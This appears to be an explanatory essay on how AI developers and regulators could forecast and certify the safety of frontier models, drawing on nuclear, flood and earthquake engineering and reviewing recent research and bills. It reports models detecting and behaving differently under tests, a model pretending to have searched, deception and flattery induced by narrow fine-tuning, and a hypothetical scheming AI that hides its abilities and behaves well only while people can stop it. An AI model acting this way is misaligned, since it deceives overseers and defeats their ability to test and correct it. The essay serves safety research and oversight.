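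DeepMind's paper also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, starting at losses of $1 billion. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill to regulate the most advanced models, similarly defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it sets no maximum probability for one. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Van Dantzig also weighed costs against benefits when he calculated the height of Dutch dikes, but he had an estimate of how often the sea would rise above them.

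Even the quantities developers measure may not be the ones they care about. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that AI evaluators have paid little attention to whether their tests measure what they are supposed to. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), giving two systems the same test does not guarantee a valid comparison. For example, one model might recognise the test and behave better as a result. Under a reporting standard called *Evaluation Cards* (2026), evaluators would publish their design before building a test and define what it measures. Such reforms would make scores easier to interpret, but somebody would still have to find the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

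### From training data to dispositions

Training a model on examples with a narrow flaw, such as bad advice on one subject, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can predict this before the training starts. They further trained 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to check for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. They held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so a forecaster had to extrapolate to stronger models and new data at once.

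Chen and colleagues scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. The researchers then had an AI read each dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A formula combined these ratings with the usual frequency of each kind of misbehaviour and the model's tendency towards it before training. This method scored 0.80.

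The improvement is smaller when measured by the average squared error of the stated probabilities. The method's error was 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who said 22% every time would have had an error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17.

The formula is precise enough to be proved wrong. It depends almost entirely on how strongly a dataset encourages misbehaviour of any kind, and much less on whether the examples match the particular misbehaviour being predicted. This fits one possible explanation, that bad examples give a model a generally bad character rather than a set of separate habits.

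This work is still far from a theory of how a developer's full training process shapes a model. The datasets had about 1,000 examples each, and the experiments did not cover reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its results. When Chen and colleagues used their ratings to remove suspect examples from real training data, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

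### Separating the causes of an error

Fusion researchers worked out why their predictions failed by adding one flaw at a time to a simulated capsule. AI developers can run similar experiments on the model itself because they can copy it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used such experiments to find out why some of OpenAI's forecasts were wrong.

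The OpenAI team takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model counts the misbehaviour in these replies, and that rate is the forecast for the new model in use. The forecast can be wrong if people ask the new model for different things, or if the simulation differs from the real product, for example in how web search works.

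To separate the two, the team also gave GPT-5.4 the openings of its own real conversations, so any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come mainly from the simulation. That difference caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

That experiment explains only the errors in the forecast. To explain the model's behaviour, researchers would have to find, for example, the part of the network that recognises a test and the part that chooses how to act, and study how each changes from one model to the next. Until they can do this for a whole language model, they will have no equivalent of the weapons laboratories' list of gates.

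### A forecast for every release

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses and fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They had improved the method after the model's release, so these were not quite forecasts made in advance. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier models that they analysed in retrospect, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

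One hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. It did so for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Most rates had hardly changed, which made "no change" hard to beat. Among the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for 8. The worst prediction was for the habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35 per 100,000.

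Developers could make such forecasts routinely. Suppose they choose one kind of failure, such as bypassing a restriction without permission, and measure it the same way for every model generation, in tests before release and in use afterwards. The table shows hypothetical results per 100,000 tasks.

| Generation | Failures in tests | Failures in use | Use divided by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 2 |
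| 2 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | Forecast: 8, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 83 | – |

Measured in doublings, the three ratios are 1, −1 and 0. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation *s* is 1. If the ratios vary independently and follow a normal distribution on this scale, the 90% range for the next one is

0 ± 2.92 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3) = ±3.37 doublings

The factor of 2.92 comes from Student's *t* distribution and is large because there are only three data points. Since 2^3.37 is about 10, the forecast for the fourth generation is 8 failures, give or take a factor of ten. If the developers had agreed to release a model only when the top of the range was below 50, they would have to hold this one back and run more tests or add safeguards.

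Suppose they release it anyway and it fails 20 times per 100,000 tasks. The outcome is inside the range, but a range that wide is hard to miss. The score that epidemic forecasters use penalises wide ranges as well as misses. This forecast did not miss, so its score is the width of its range, 6.7 doublings. Someone who had predicted the third generation's rate of 10, give or take a factor of four, would have beaten it with a lower score of 4. The developers would have to publish both scores, add the new result to the table and forecast the fifth generation. If the ratios stay as scattered as before, the range shrinks to a factor of about 3.6 either way after 13 generations.

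### What ten successes would show

Even if the next ten outcomes all fall inside their 90% ranges, the forecasts could still miss about one time in four in the long run. Ten successes in a row would occur about 35% of the time if the ranges were accurate (0.9^10), and 5% of the time if they contained only 74% of outcomes.

Ten successes would be good evidence that developers can follow gradual changes in carelessness or dishonesty. They would be much weaker evidence about a generation that crosses into the critical regime, because an AI that behaves well only while people can stop it might produce the same successes.

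Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the developers' methods produce an AI of this kind. If such an AI never gives itself away, ten successes are equally likely whether or not the methods produce one, so the chance stays at 10%. If it has a 20% chance of giving itself away in each generation, the probability that it gets through all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and Bayes's rule reduces the 10% to about 1.2%. If the chance of giving itself away is 2% per generation, the 10% falls only to about 8%.

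The value of a model's good record depends on how often testing would expose a hidden motive, which can't be determined from the record itself. Developers could estimate this rate by training some models to behave well only under supervision and counting how many the testers catch. But a planted motive may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, so the estimate could be too high.

Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do. Their method can also miss rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

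OpenAI's four models in the study came out within about eight months. At that pace, a record of 13 releases would take about two years to build. But models released two months apart may differ little, and correct forecasts of small changes are weak evidence that a forecast of a large change would also be correct.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that its tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not match the stealth of the best humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the same claim about Gemini in actual use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best, and an AI that schemes has a reason to hide its ability. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, the reviewers argued that behavioural tests are never enough for a high-stakes decision about a system whose internal workings nobody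 can inspect. Aircraft regulators, for example, also examine how a company designs and builds its products.

Safety cases come from industries where engineers write a specification, build to it and then freeze the design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI fits this process poorly because developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, they often have no agreed correct answer to test against, and a supplier may update a model without telling the company that relies on it. The paper offers templates that combine test results, evidence about a model's internal mechanisms and data from real use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) also reworks AI safety cases using methods from established industries. Better templates make it easier to see which evidence is missing, but developers would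 still need a way to produce that evidence.

A well-organised document can also hide the fact that nobody understands the system, especially if an AI wrote it. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the person who approves a model to show that they can explain the safety argument, challenge it and predict what would happen if conditions changed. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

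The most ambitious proposal is to replace part of the evidence with mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

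Programmers already use formal verification to prove that some software meets its specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) says that it remains rare in working systems because it takes experts so much effort, and tests AI agents that search for the proofs. If the agents succeed, proofs could require much less expert effort. A world model that a verifier can analyse is harder to produce. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn one, and cites early results on measuring such a model's errors. This is mostly a research programme, not a working system.

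A proof would show that the conclusion follows from the world model, but the model could still be wrong. A correct proof that Tohoku's sea walls were high enough for a magnitude 8 earthquake would not have saved anyone in 2011, because the earthquake was magnitude 9. Proofs are more promising for narrow jobs, such as controlling a machine whose physics engineers know well, than for an AI that talks to millions of people.

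### Machines that stop and ask

Capacity design protects people in a building even when engineers have underestimated the earthquake. An AI system with an equivalent safeguard would recognise an unfamiliar situation and do something harmless. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes work with this aim.

In one experiment, an AI was trained on a video game called CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to reach the coin about 95% of the time. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand wall. It had learned to reach the wall, and nothing in its training had distinguished that goal from reaching the coin.

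Plaut and colleagues then let the AI hand control to a mentor when it was unsure. The two best rules were simple. Under one, the AI asked for help when it did not clearly favour any one move. Under the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at each step, so the longer a level took, the more likely it was to have asked. Some more sophisticated ways of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. Plaut calls the success moderate at best, and notes that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the AI might do damage before it asked.

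Unlike a steel beam, which cannot choose whether to bend, an AI could choose not to ask for help. Plaut accepts that an AI with bad aims would avoid asking, and wants developers to train AI systems to remain unsure of their objective so that they have a reason to ask. But this again requires predicting what training produces. Limits outside the model, such as restricted permissions, do not depend on its cooperation, though a sufficiently capable AI might get around them.

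### Who can refuse

Assessors can enforce a margin only if they can stop a release. The European Commission has had partial power to do this since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to the most advanced models for testing, fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. However, it prefers to start with a dialogue, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal as the most extreme measure. Withdrawing a model would not undo a disaster that had already happened.

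US reviews of new models before release are voluntary, under an executive order that Roll Call reported in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would have licensed organisations assess the largest developers at least every six months. Assessors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even for use inside the company, but the assessors could not block it themselves. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved unsafe and they had missed the problem, which would give them a reason to predict well. In September the bill was still pending before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

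Other proposals differ mainly in who may block a model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to give the federal government that power. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and assessors would need no licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, but credits the draft with better provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic has said it will revise the part that overrides state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another framework, under which a government body must evaluate every model but cannot block any,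 and developers may release a model if its evaluation is late.

A reviewer's authority is of little use without time and expertise. Finland's nuclear regulator and its outside experts spent more than 250 person-years on the Onkalo repository before approving it. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and the reviewers had only limited contact with the company.

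### How AI differs from the older fields

Unlike warheads, some AI models behave differently because they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. Replaying real conversations as tests largely solves this problem for everyday requests, since the model labelled the replays as tests only slightly more often than it did real conversations. This method does not help with situations that have never occurred in a real conversation, such as a chance to seize power.

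Every AI model is a new object, whereas weapons laboratories try to keep each warhead close to a tested design. Still, lessons about training data may carry over from one model to the next, because in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the choice of data affected misbehaviour more than the choice of model did.

AI developers have no archive of full-scale tests like the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear explosions. They are building archives of ordinary use, which do not include the critical regime. Outsiders can study some of these records. OpenAI's forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.4 when they used a public collection of old chatbot conversations, compared with 1.75 when they used the company's own recent data.

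Competition is harder to answer. The DeepMind review lasted three months, and OpenAI's models in the forecasting study came out about two months apart, so a careful review could be out of date before it was finished. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Toby Ord, argues that spies would keep rival AI projects at similar stages, as they did with nuclear projects in the 1940s, so a leading project that left its safety work until the end would have little time for it. Another warns that investment in safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

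Hatz writes that nuclear policies may not transfer to AI because software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies dominate AI research, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. She still finds the comparison useful because it supplies concepts and shows which policies are unlikely to work. However, the works she reviews are about governance and strategy, and contain little about how to certify something without testing it.

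AI has a large advantage because experiments on it are easy to run. Chen and colleagues' 5,000 forecasting questions required more than 300 training runs, while a warhead design usually had only a handful of nuclear tests. AI researchers can also rerun the same model from the same point with one word changed, which nobody can do with a warhead or the climate. They could therefore measure how often motives planted in a model escape detection, or how far a theory of training holds as models get stronger, before they need the answers for a model they could not correct.
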